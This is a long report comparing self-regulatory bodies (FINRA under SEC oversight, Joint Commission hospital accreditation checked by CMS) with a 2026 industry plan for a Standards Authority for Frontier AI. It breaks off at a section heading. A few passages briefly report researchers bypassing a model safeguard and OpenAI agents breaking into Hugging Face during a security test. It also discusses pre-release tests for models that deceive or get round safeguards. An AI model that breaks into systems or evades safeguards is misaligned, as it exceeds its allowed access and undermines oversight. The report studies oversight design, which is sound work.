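The NASD also committed itself to spending an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance, examination and enforcement.

The SEC did not expect better governance to be enough, so it also changed how the market worked. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) describe new rules on handling orders, phased in from January 1997. The most significant change brought dealers' orders on electronic networks such as Instinet into Nasdaq's public display of the best prices. This made it harder for dealers to offer one another better prices than they showed the public. Because the new rules began to take effect so soon after the NASD's reorganisation, it is hard to credit any later improvement in prices to the reorganisation alone.

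The separate subsidiaries still had the same parent. The full break came a decade later, when Nasdaq became an exchange in its own right and the SEC approved changes to the NASD's rules in June 2006 to reflect the split. FINRA therefore had no stock market of its own to protect when it began in 2007.

### What the results show

FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used these records to study misconduct across the industry from 2005 to 2015. They counted events such as regulatory sanctions, lost arbitration cases and settled customer complaints as misconduct. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share exceeded 15%.

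Roughly a third of the advisers with a record of misconduct had offended more than once. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many soon found work at another firm, often one that already employed a high proportion of offenders.

These figures reflect badly on FINRA, which registers all of these people and could bar more of them. They do not show that brokers would behave better under a government agency, because the study has no comparable group of brokers outside FINRA. A stricter body might record more misconduct because it would catch more. But the repeat offences are hard to excuse, because FINRA already had the information to identify the riskiest people. In 2021 the SEC approved a FINRA rule that can require firms with many past offences to set aside money they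 cannot freely withdraw.

Congress also requires GAO to review the SEC's supervision of FINRA every three years. GAO's *SEC Could Take Further Actions to Help Achieve Its FINRA Oversight Goals* (2021) covered fiscal years 2018 to 2020, and InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra* reports that the GAO review drew on 69 SEC reviews. The SEC has since adopted ways to measure its own performance and procedures for following up on significant findings, according to Financial Planning's *SEC changes FINRA exams based on watchdog recommendations*.

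GAO's *SEC's Oversight of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024) counted 21 new SEC inspections of FINRA's programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. They covered eight of the ten subjects that Congress had listed, including conflicts of interest, and the SEC dealt with the other two separately. The SEC reported meeting its new goals, including a target for findings on which FINRA agreed to take corrective action. Meeting that target shows that FINRA cooperates with the SEC, but it provides little evidence of whether investors are safer.

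Outsiders cannot judge the SEC's inspections of FINRA because GAO removed whatever the SEC considered sensitive from the public version of its report. Financial Planning's *SEC blocks details of FINRA exams, again* criticizes the SEC for not disclosing what it had made FINRA change, or why. Investors can look up a broker's record, but they cannot read the SEC's assessment of FINRA, which keeps those records.

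### Why the Constitution requires a supervisor

American courts have long held that Congress cannot simply hand government power to a private group. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set terms of employment for the rest of the industry. The Court objected that private parties could use the law against competitors with opposing interests, much as the NASD's New York committees later did. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a new coal law under which producers proposed prices but a government agency set them. A private body may therefore help regulate an industry if a public agency keeps the final say.

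Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Utah, tested whether FINRA met this condition. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion, largely over how it had charged its customers, and told it to stop those practices. Alpine appealed within FINRA, which put the expulsion on hold. Alpine sued after FINRA accused it in 2023 of repeatedly disobeying the order to stop and began a faster proceeding that could expel it before the SEC reviewed the decision.

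On 22 November 2024, the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that Alpine would probably win its argument that FINRA cannot expel a firm before the SEC reviews the decision. An expelled firm cannot trade, so Alpine might have gone out of business before the SEC could reverse the expulsion. FINRA's decision would then have been final in practice, even though the statute provides for SEC review. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time for seeking review had passed.

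The ruling let FINRA continue its proceeding and did not hold that FINRA itself was unconstitutional. Alpine had also argued that FINRA's hearing officers used government power without a proper appointment. The majority refused to halt the proceeding on that ground because Alpine had not shown that merely taking part would cause irreparable harm. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding.

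The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. Later that month, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it upheld a telephone subsidy programme that relies on a private administrator, because the Federal Communications Commission still made the decisions. Both outcomes fit the principle of the 1940 coal case. They leave open whether FINRA may bar an individual broker, whose career could also end within months, before the SEC reviews FINRA's decision.

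This principle limits how independent of government a body like FINRA can be. Congress could not free FINRA from SEC oversight while letting FINRA keep the power to shut firms down, even if the SEC now answers to the White House, as Gadinis argues.

### A FINRA without an SEC

A purely voluntary body would avoid the constitutional difficulty because it would use no government power. But firms could leave it, and a firm it treated unfairly could not appeal to a public agency.

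A copy of FINRA with no regulator above it would also lack anyone with the power to correct it. Publicity led some Nasdaq dealers to change their prices within days. But an agency that could demand the NASD's records and punish it was needed to establish what the NASD had known and to make it give up the committees' veto over disciplinary cases. If the largest members captured a body with no such agency above it, journalists and researchers might still expose the problem, but nobody could order the body to open its files or reform.

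## Hospital accreditation checked by government inspectors

The Joint Commission is a private non-profit that inspects most American hospitals. Until 2020, government inspectors regularly visited a sample of the hospitals it had just inspected to look for problems it had missed. Neither INPO's evaluators nor the accountants' peer reviewers were checked as regularly.

### A private pass in place of a government one

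In 1965 Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. Hospitals had to meet federal health and safety conditions to receive Medicare payments, and Congress decided that accreditation by the Joint Commission, a private body, would generally satisfy those conditions. According to GAO's *Medicare* (2004), Congress also barred the government from setting hospital standards higher than the Commission's. It did so in deference to the medical and hospital associations that sponsored accreditation. Congress removed this restriction in 1972 but left the Commission's special status in the statute.

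Accreditation is voluntary. A hospital can ask its state's inspection agency to certify it instead, but most prefer a private accreditor. In 2002 the Joint Commission accredited 82% of the hospitals in Medicare, and those hospitals received about $98 billion of the $109 billion Medicare spent on hospital care. The Commission has since gained competitors. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare and regulates accreditors, reports that the Commission covered about 2,900 of the 3,500 accredited hospitals in fiscal 2021 (*FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)*, 2025).

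Hospitals pay for their own inspections through fees to the accreditor, and a dissatisfied hospital can switch to another one. Brokers cannot leave FINRA as easily. In 2004, associations of hospitals, doctors and dentists also chose 21 of the 29 members of the Joint Commission's board. The Joint Commission had little independence from the hospitals it checked, judging by its funding and board appointments.

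The Joint Commission rarely failed hospitals. Of the 1,524 it surveyed under its old procedures in 2003, it gave 13 a conditional accreditation and did not move to deny accreditation to any. In fiscal 2021 it surveyed 913 hospitals and denied four, while DNV, a smaller rival, surveyed 167 and denied 13. Accreditors must turn away new applicants with a serious deficiency, but that rule does not explain the gap, because the two bodies surveyed similar numbers of new applicants (35 and 42). DNV's applicants may have been worse. But CMS has found accreditors classifying serious deficiencies as minor ones, which would make denials rarer than they should be.

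### How the repeat inspection worked

CMS calls the repeat inspection a validation survey. In the early 2000s, the agency received a monthly list of hospitals that the Joint Commission was about to inspect. It removed any that had undergone a validation survey in the previous three years and drew a random sample from the rest. State inspectors had to finish their own inspection within 60 days of the Commission's visit, before the hospital had time to change much.

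The state inspectors judged each hospital against Medicare's conditions, which are broad requirements on subjects such as nursing, infection control and building safety. GAO calls a failure to meet a whole condition a "serious deficiency". Such a failure substantially limits a hospital's ability to give adequate care, or endangers patients.

Two experts at CMS then compared the two sets of findings. Nurses reviewed questions of care, and building engineers reviewed the premises. They counted a serious deficiency as missed if the Commission had reported nothing comparable and the problem had probably existed when its inspectors visited. The Commission could dispute a finding and offer more evidence. CMS had no written rules for these comparisons and relied on the experts' judgment.

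CMS used the results to calculate a disparity rate, the share of all revisited hospitals where the accreditor had missed at least one serious deficiency. CMS treated a rate of 20% or more as grounds for reviewing an accreditor's status.

The disparity rate is a flawed measure because it depends on the condition of the hospitals as well as the skill of the inspectors. In GAO's example, 14 of 79 revisited hospitals have serious deficiencies. An accreditor that missed all 14 would have a disparity rate of 18% and would pass.

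### What GAO found in 2004

GAO examined 500 hospitals that both the Joint Commission and state inspectors had surveyed in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 of them. At 123 of those 157 hospitals, or 78%, the Commission had found no comparable problem. Across all the hospitals, the Commission had missed 167 of the 241 serious deficiencies, or 69%.

| Type of serious deficiency | Found by state inspectors | Missed by the Joint Commission | Share missed |
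|---|---|---|---|
| Building and fire safety | 107 | 87 | 81% |
| Care of patients | 134 | 80 | 60% |
| All | 241 | 167 | 69% |

The Commission did worst on buildings, where it relied partly on hospitals' own assessments. Since 1995 hospitals had checked their own compliance with the fire safety code and drawn up plans to correct any faults. If a hospital was following an approved plan, the Commission's inspectors did not record the faults that remained. State agencies generally surveyed fire safety separately.

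The patient care problems that the Commission missed are harder to explain by procedure. It missed two problems that state inspectors found at a Texas hospital in 2000: staff were preparing and giving drugs in breach of the law, and nurses who were not employees were poorly supervised.

### The Joint Commission's objections

Dennis O'Leary, the Commission's president, replied that state inspectors had found the hospitals in compliance with 98% of Medicare's requirements and that GAO had played this down (American Medical News, 2004). His figure was correct, since the inspectors had checked 22 conditions at each of 500 hospitals, about 11,000 in all, and found 241 failures. But it measures the hospitals' compliance rather than the quality of the Commission's inspections, because an accreditor that approved every hospital without visiting any would also have been right about 98% of the conditions.

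The Commission had a better point about the 78% figure, which readers could easily take to mean that the Commission missed problems at 78% of all hospitals. The figure covers only hospitals where state inspectors found problems. It also doesn't generalize to all accredited hospitals, because CMS was more likely to select some hospitals than others for its sample.

It also argued that some of the disagreement came from the gap between the two visits, from new requirements it was still phasing in, and from state inspectors' own interpretations and biases. CMS's experts had tried to allow for the gap, and some of the faults could not have been new. At an Alabama hospital, for example, nobody had carried out the required annual inspections of the fire alarms and extinguishers, a lapse that would not normally arise within 60 days.

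The most serious difficulty is that the state inspectors did not provide a consistent benchmark. Agencies in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45% of their validation surveys, while Florida and New York found them in fewer than 10% and Louisiana found none. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog, had already pointed out in 1999 that the two sets of inspectors worked to different standards and that the federal agency ran no validation surveys of the states.

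Two careful teams that inspect the same hospital will each miss something the other finds. To learn how much of the 69% came from ordinary human error, CMS would have had to send a second state team to some hospitals and count what the first state team had missed. Without those second visits, GAO's figures show that the Joint Commission missed many real problems, but not how much worse it was than a typical government inspector. Repeat inspections of AI evaluators would need the same control.

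### The most recent miss rates

The disparity rate for hospitals was 42% in fiscal 2019, five percentage points lower than the year before, according to CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026). The same calculation for GAO's sample gives about 25%. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the later CMS figure averages several accreditors, and stricter state inspectors or worse hospitals would also raise it. Still, the comparison gives no evidence that accreditors had become better at finding what state inspectors find.

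Rates for other providers in 2019 ranged from 46% for critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, to 8% for agencies that send nurses to patients' homes. Building safety probably explains part of the gap, since home care agencies have no wards that need fire protection.

These were the last results for a full year. CMS suspended validation surveys in March 2020 because of the pandemic, so its August 2025 report to Congress could add only about five months of new surveys. CMS had already cut its target in fiscal 2003, from about 5% of the Commission's hospitals each year to about 1%, or roughly 75 hospitals. GAO calculated that this would raise the margin of error on a typical estimate from 6 percentage points to 11.4.

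CMS has also tried sending state inspectors along with the accreditor's team to grade its work. It made 30 of these observations in fiscal 2019, paused the trial that August and resumed it in fiscal 2024. Observation removes the dispute over timing, because everyone sees the hospital on the same day, and it spares the hospital a second inspection. But inspectors tend to be more careful when they know they are being watched, as GAO had found in nursing homes. Observation is therefore a poor replacement for a repeat inspection, which tests the accreditor's ordinary work.

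### Whether patients did better

A missed deficiency matters most if it harms patients. In *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (BMJ, 2018), Lam, Figueroa and colleagues looked for such harm by comparing 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. They used the records of more than four million Medicare patients aged 65 or over.

| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
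|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, 6 surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant by the study's threshold, and they favored different groups of hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those with other accreditors.

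The study is observational, and hospitals choose their inspector. State-inspected hospitals were more often small and rural, and statistical adjustment may not have removed all the effects of those differences. The study also included no uninspected hospitals, so it cannot show whether inspection itself saves lives.

These results weaken both sides' claims. The Joint Commission says its standards are more comprehensive than Medicare's, but patients at its hospitals were no more likely to survive. If its inspectors were missing dangers that state inspectors routinely caught and corrected, one might expect a higher death rate at accredited hospitals, but the study did not find one. Some of the missed deficiencies may rarely affect patients. Others, such as a neglected fire alarm, would affect death rates only if there were a fire.

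### A regulator that could not discipline the inspector

The Joint Commission's disparity rate was above 20% in each of the three years GAO studied. Any other accreditor with that record would have faced a review, and CMS could then have put it on probation for a year and withdrawn its status if it did not improve. CMS could do none of this to the Commission's hospital programme, because Congress had written the programme's status into law. CMS could only negotiate with the Commission and report to Congress, and the inspector general described CMS's feedback to the Commission as "more deferential than directive". CMS could still remove an individual hospital's accredited standing, as it did with a Californian hospital in 2000 over failures that included infection control.

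In 2002, for example, CMS made five recommendations on fire safety, including that hospitals have qualified people, such as fire marshals, carry out their self-assessments. The Commission rejected that one, said it already had policies covering two others, and agreed to look into the remaining two.

CMS had more success with the Commission's hospice accreditation programme, over which it had more power because the programme needed its approval. When the Commission applied for that approval in 1999, CMS made it switch to unannounced hospice inspections. The Commission was still giving hospitals notice of their inspections in 2004, and planned to stop in 2006.

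Senator Charles Grassley and Representative Pete Stark, who had requested GAO's study, announced a bill the day the study was published (*News Conference with Rep. Pete Stark of California*, 2004). The Commission told GAO it had no objection to the change, but Congress did not pass it until 2008, in the Medicare Improvements for Patients and Providers Act. The act gave the Commission two years to apply for approval like its competitors.

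CMS can now refuse or withdraw that approval, which lasts at most six years. It renewed the Commission's approval for hospitals in June 2025 (PolicyRisk, *Joint Commission Gets CMS Nod to Keep Accrediting Hospitals Smoothly*, 2025), even though the average disparity rate for hospital accreditors in the last full year of surveys was twice the old threshold. Withdrawal would be hard to carry out because state agencies or rival accreditors would have to take on some 2,900 hospitals, so probation is a more believable threat.

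### Selling advice to the hospitals it inspects

Several accreditors also sell consulting. The Joint Commission does so through an affiliate, Joint Commission Resources. A consultant may explain the standards, review a hospital's procedures, or run a mock inspection and write up the results. The same organisation can therefore earn money both from preparing a hospital for an inspection and from carrying it out.

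In September 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* raised concerns about accreditors' performance and their sale of advice to hospitals they accredit, and CMS began an investigation. When the agency asked for public comments in December 2018, it received 128, split about evenly over whether the practice created a conflict of interest. Most of those who saw no conflict were accreditors or hospitals that bought the advice. Critics feared that an accreditor might overlook faults at a client's hospital to make its advice look effective, or exaggerate faults to sell more of it. Many of the defenders wrongly believed that a CMS policy already required accreditors to keep their advisory work separate from accreditation.

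Nobody in this dispute compared inspection results for hospitals that bought advice with results for hospitals that did not. The case against consulting therefore rests on the obvious incentive and on examples of lax controls elsewhere. CMS had recently found two accreditors' inspectors who also worked for a facility that their accreditor was inspecting.

In February 2024 CMS proposed to forbid an accreditor from selling advice to a facility before its first inspection, in the 12 months before a repeat inspection, or in response to a complaint about the facility. An accreditor's owners, inspectors and other employees would have had to stay out of inspections of any facility they had ties to in the previous two years. Accreditors with poor disparity rates would have had to publish a plan of correction. Some commenters objected that Congress had never given CMS authority over accreditors' business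 practices.

CMS (2026) announced the final rule on 12 June 2026. It restricts certain consulting services and requires more training for inspectors, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Issues Final Rule to Strengthen Oversight of Health Care Accrediting Organizations*. It also makes accreditors use Medicare's own standards, which should weaken the old argument that accreditors and government inspectors were looking for different things. Slater (2026), in *CMS Finalizes Accrediting Organization Standards*, notes that CMS was also responding to cases of accreditors warning facilities before a visit, two decades after the Joint Commission had planned to stop doing so.

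The rule takes effect on 16 June 2027. The 2024 proposals did not change the fees that hospitals pay for accreditation itself, so an accreditor that gives up consulting will still depend on income from the hospitals it inspects.

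## The AI developers' plan for a standards authority

The largest AI developers already had a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, when they began planning their own version of FINRA. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work on safety and common standards. By July 2026, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the forum, according to the South African news site TechCentral.

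Forum members can compare methods and agree on good practice, but a company can belong without any outsider testing its models or checking that it has kept its promises. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary by 李 of The Information's reporting, gives the fullest account of the newer plan. It describes a body that would have more power to carry out its standards and might take part directly in testing. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that this would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation.

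### Hassabis's proposal

The new plan followed a clash between Anthropic and the US government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was but had to switch off both models worldwide. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the company then negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established rules to follow. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

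Demis Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, he asked the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by the industry.

The body would first decide which models count as "Frontier-class" by setting thresholds on a group of benchmarks, which it would update as AI improved. Any model that reached the thresholds would qualify, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer had released it openly. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

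A developer would then share each frontier model with the body for up to 30 days before release. Testers would measure what the model could do in cybersecurity, biology and other dangerous fields, and check whether it deceived people or tried to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with national security tests. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. If the risks became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

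Hassabis commits to less independence from members than the press coverage suggested. He writes that the board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but does not say how many. The often repeated phrase "majority-independent board" comes from Axios, which interviewed him and also reported that industry and government would have seats. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, so a board with only a few outsiders would be a less independent version of FINRA's.

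The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model a few days before launch and still comply. The same figure appears in President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which invites developers to give the government early access to some models. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI adviser, praised the cut because developers could now take part without delaying a release. A month may be enough to run a prepared set of tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange result.

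Developers would also help write the first tests, so they would know a good deal about how their own models would be examined. Hassabis accepts that this cannot last, and wants the body eventually to build "held-out" tests, which developers have never seen and so cannot train a model to pass.

A review just before release would also miss accidents that happen earlier. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models and code, during a security test rather than while a customer was using them. An inspector would have had a chance of preventing the break-in only by examining OpenAI's testing practices well before any launch date.

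Within a day, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had spoken well of the proposal, although Musk called it only "a good starting point for discussions". Hassabis wanted the body to be working before the end of the year.

### How the government dropped out

The White House had already shown that Hassabis's compulsory stage would be hard to reach. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the June order, after Musk, Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lobbied against it overnight. Even the milder order he signed states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of AI models, so the government would have needed other legal authority to make a pass compulsory.

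For a few weeks in July, a partnership between the administration and the AI industry still looked likely. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with the industry's help. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the two sides could soon agree on one.

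Officials then drafted an executive order, separate from the one Trump had signed in June, to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* described the draft, citing two people who had seen it. The order had made no progress by the end of the summer.

Accounts of the failure differ. 李 attributes it to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Both are probably right, since Huang advises Trump informally. Huang also has a commercial interest, because frontier developers train their models on Nvidia's chips and a coordinated slowdown could reduce its sales. He has said that predictions of human extinction have no scientific basis.

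The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections, so a law was also unlikely, and the three companies went ahead without a government partner.

A purely private body was therefore the companies' second choice, which counts against the suspicion that they designed it to escape supervision. In practice, though, the result is still an industry body on its own, as it would be if they had.

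### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The name, Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and nearly all the details come from unnamed sources in The Information's story of 24 September. Stan's outlet had not verified them independently, and any of them could change before a launch.

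According to 李's summary, the authority would:

- support testing by third parties before a developer deploys a model;
- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how developers should carry out safety commitments that they have already made voluntarily;
- certify outside audit organisations and individual auditors.

If the authority did only these things, it would write standards and certify outside auditors, who would do most of the inspecting. INPO, by contrast, sends its own teams into plants. The arrangement would depend heavily on certification. A developer would presumably still choose and pay its auditor, as American audit firms chose their peer reviewers, and the authority would have to notice when a certified auditor had become too lenient.

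The working group has not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some frontier models. Some members of the group think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complicated tests and want the authority to add its own, but nobody has settled how the two would divide the work. Two sets of tests could catch more problems than one, but could also let a developer publicise whichever result it preferred. OpenAI has backed both a stronger CAISI and a separate project called Appia, which is meant to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply (OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*).

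The authority's membership is also unclear. The authority would set the benchmarks for determining which models need an evaluation, and the working group expects to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round. Its standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Meta's absence would be a serious gap, since Zuckerberg opposed the government version and nobody could require him to join a private one.

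The working group has discussed several well-known people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; the investor David Friedberg; and Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to Trump until June, who once promised that "there will not be an FDA for AI". The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not formally approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

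Judging by these names, the companies want people whom both parties and AI researchers will trust. The two researchers also illustrate the shortage of independent experts that troubled the accountants' Public Oversight Board. Christiano has ties to one of the companies the authority would check and to the government centre whose work it might duplicate. METR might want the authority to certify it as an auditor. Neither fact makes them unsuitable, but the authority would need rules on when they must stand aside.

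Nobody has explained what the authority could do to a developer that broke its rules. A developer that left the authority could keep selling its models, whereas a brokerage firm that FINRA expels loses its business. The authority might publish its findings or withdraw a certificate, and either could hurt a developer whose customers or insurers cared about certification, but none of the reports mentions these penalties.

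The authority does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. A news aggregator claimed in October that it had formally launched, but no reliable report confirms this. The companies had hoped to open it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The three developers may need auditors before the authority can certify any. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI in September, including all three developers planning the authority, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. If each company chooses its auditor and the terms of the audit before the authority is operating, the authority may find it hard to impose stricter terms later.

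### What rivals may agree on

Competing companies generally break American antitrust law if they agree to limit what they produce or delay selling it. A joint safety body gives competitors a regular reason to meet, and some of what they want to discuss there is close to such an agreement. The Nasdaq dealers showed that rivals can restrain competition without a written contract.

A legal analysis on the website Mondaq separates the subjects that developers can more easily discuss with one another from the harder ones. They can probably share information about weaknesses in their models, attempted misuse, incidents and defences. The precedent is a 2014 policy statement in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signatures of known threats. The statement did not cover prices,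 output, customers or business plans.

Talks about models' capabilities, release dates, training spending or the pace of development are riskier, because companies compete on all of these. Each developer can slow down on its own, but if three agree to slow down together, customers may get a worse product for longer, and a court may treat the agreement as a cartel even if the companies consider it a precaution.

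Most of the authority's reported tasks are among the easier cases, especially a common format for incident reports. Technical standards are more delicate, since a standard can shut out a company that cannot afford to meet it. The coordinated slowdown in Hassabis's proposal is the hardest case, and it is also the power that the companies' leaders seem to value most. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the industry should be able to coordinate to give itself time to build AI safely (CNA).

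Some in the industry have therefore asked for an exemption from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, replied that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an effort to keep competitors away from established businesses. He worries that the largest developers would help write rules that only they could afford to follow, and that an exemption would stop their smaller rivals from suing.

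Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, sees no need for an exemption because the law does not forbid genuine cooperation on safety. His argument is persuasive for shared warnings and joint tests. It is less helpful to a developer that wants to propose a joint delay, because the dispute is over whether a delay is genuine cooperation or a limit on output.

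The Justice Department has a procedure for such doubts, called a business review. Companies describe a plan before they carry it out, and the department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, has invited frontier developers to discuss their concerns with the department, which was considering new guidance on AI safety.

A favourable letter from the department would protect the authority only in part. It would state the department's own intentions and might persuade a judge, but a state government or a private competitor could still sue. Only Congress can create an exemption. A company that feared a private lawsuit might therefore agree to common incident reports but refuse to discuss a slowdown, even with the department's approval.

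Losing the government partner also weakens the developers' legal defense. If a federal agency had reviewed and approved a joint delay, the developers could at least have pointed to a public decision that it was necessary. Without one, they would be asking a court to trust three competitors' judgment that all of them should sell less.

### Private or public control

Hassabis favors a private body for its speed and skill. He expects the tests to need replacing perhaps every three months, and he thinks only substantial industry money can attract the best researchers and pay for the computing they need. A government agency would probably struggle to match that speed or skill. But this argument concerns only who should do the testing. Hassabis also wanted the government to back the tests and eventually to keep models that failed them off the market, and reports of the private plan mention neither.

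In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called instead for a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal authority to block unsafe models. No developer could leave such a system, so none could gain by releasing a dangerous model while its rivals waited. Anthropic has since joined the private plan, which is reasonable enough while Congress has created no agency. On 30 November, Amodei and the head of OpenAI were still calling for tighter rules, and both cited their companies' decisions to pause work on models that fell short (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

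The main objection to Amodei's agency is that a government able to block a dangerous model could also block a model because its maker had annoyed the President. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warned after the June shutdown that export controls had become a tool against any "inconvenient" company. The warning is sound, but it applies with or without a new agency. TechCentral points out that the White House already has export controls and would keep them whether or not the industry built a standards authority. An agency that had to apply published criteria and defend its decisions in court might leave the President less discretion than he has now.

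Gadinis draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger and wants private standards and private auditors, modeled on accounting. Professional accounting bodies founded an international committee in 1973 to write accounting standards. It remained a club of those bodies for about 25 years, then became an independent board whose standards more than 140 jurisdictions now require. Gadinis also argues that governments tend to copy what companies have already built, and cites the European Union's AI Act as an example.

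The strongest objection to Gadinis's argument comes from his own history. By his account, the accountants' club reformed because the SEC refused to recognise its standards until it became independent, and the accountants badly wanted that recognition. If no American regulator can act independently of the White House, as Gadinis believes, it is hard to see who would put the same pressure on the AI companies. Other governments might, since the developers want to sell in Europe and elsewhere, but they would have to agree on what to ask for.

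Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that any voluntary scheme is enough. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he wants developers' decisions to serve the public interest. He has also compared the AI proposals with two international bodies, the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. He believes both succeeded because ignoring them had serious consequences. With voluntary compliance, in his words, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He adds that a process confined to the companies could let governments appear to act while doing nothing.

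INPO is only a partial exception, because the utilities that follow its advice also share an insurer and face a regulator that can shut down their reactors. The AI companies could try to replicate the insurer's role by making insurance or large contracts depend on a certified audit, but they cannot create a regulator with that kind of power.

On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations under which California, rather than the companies, would set the minimum standards. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they call for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, including the period before release that Hassabis's 30 days do not cover. They would also let the state order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. The legislature has not yet turned the recommendations into law.

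Some critics want the courts to act first. In November four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's company to stop them from developing AI models, citing the executives' own warnings about the risks (CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*).

Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel", agrees that AI needs guardrails. In a blog post on 13 September, he wrote that the dispute was over who writes the rules, who takes part and whose interests the rules protect. He has a stake in this, because strict rules could burden a company of Cohere's size more than they would burden Google. But the history of self-regulation among brokers supports his concern, because established dealers used the New York committees of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) to hold up competitors'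 applications.

Hassabis would address the complaint about cost by exempting models below the frontier, which would spare start-ups and universities the expense of testing. A company would lose the exemption once its models could compete with those of the authority's founders, who will by then have written the tests and chosen the thresholds. FINRA deals with a similar problem by letting small firms elect three of its governors. Hassabis would give open-source developers a place on the board, but nobody has said whether a smaller company with closed models, such as Cohere, would get a vote.

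## Outside assessors and rival developers checking AI companies

The planned standards authority has not opened, but outsiders already carry out some checks on AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine some of its internal systems, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors. These arrangements are all voluntary, so their effectiveness depends heavily on what the checker can do if a company refuses access or disputes a finding.

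### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

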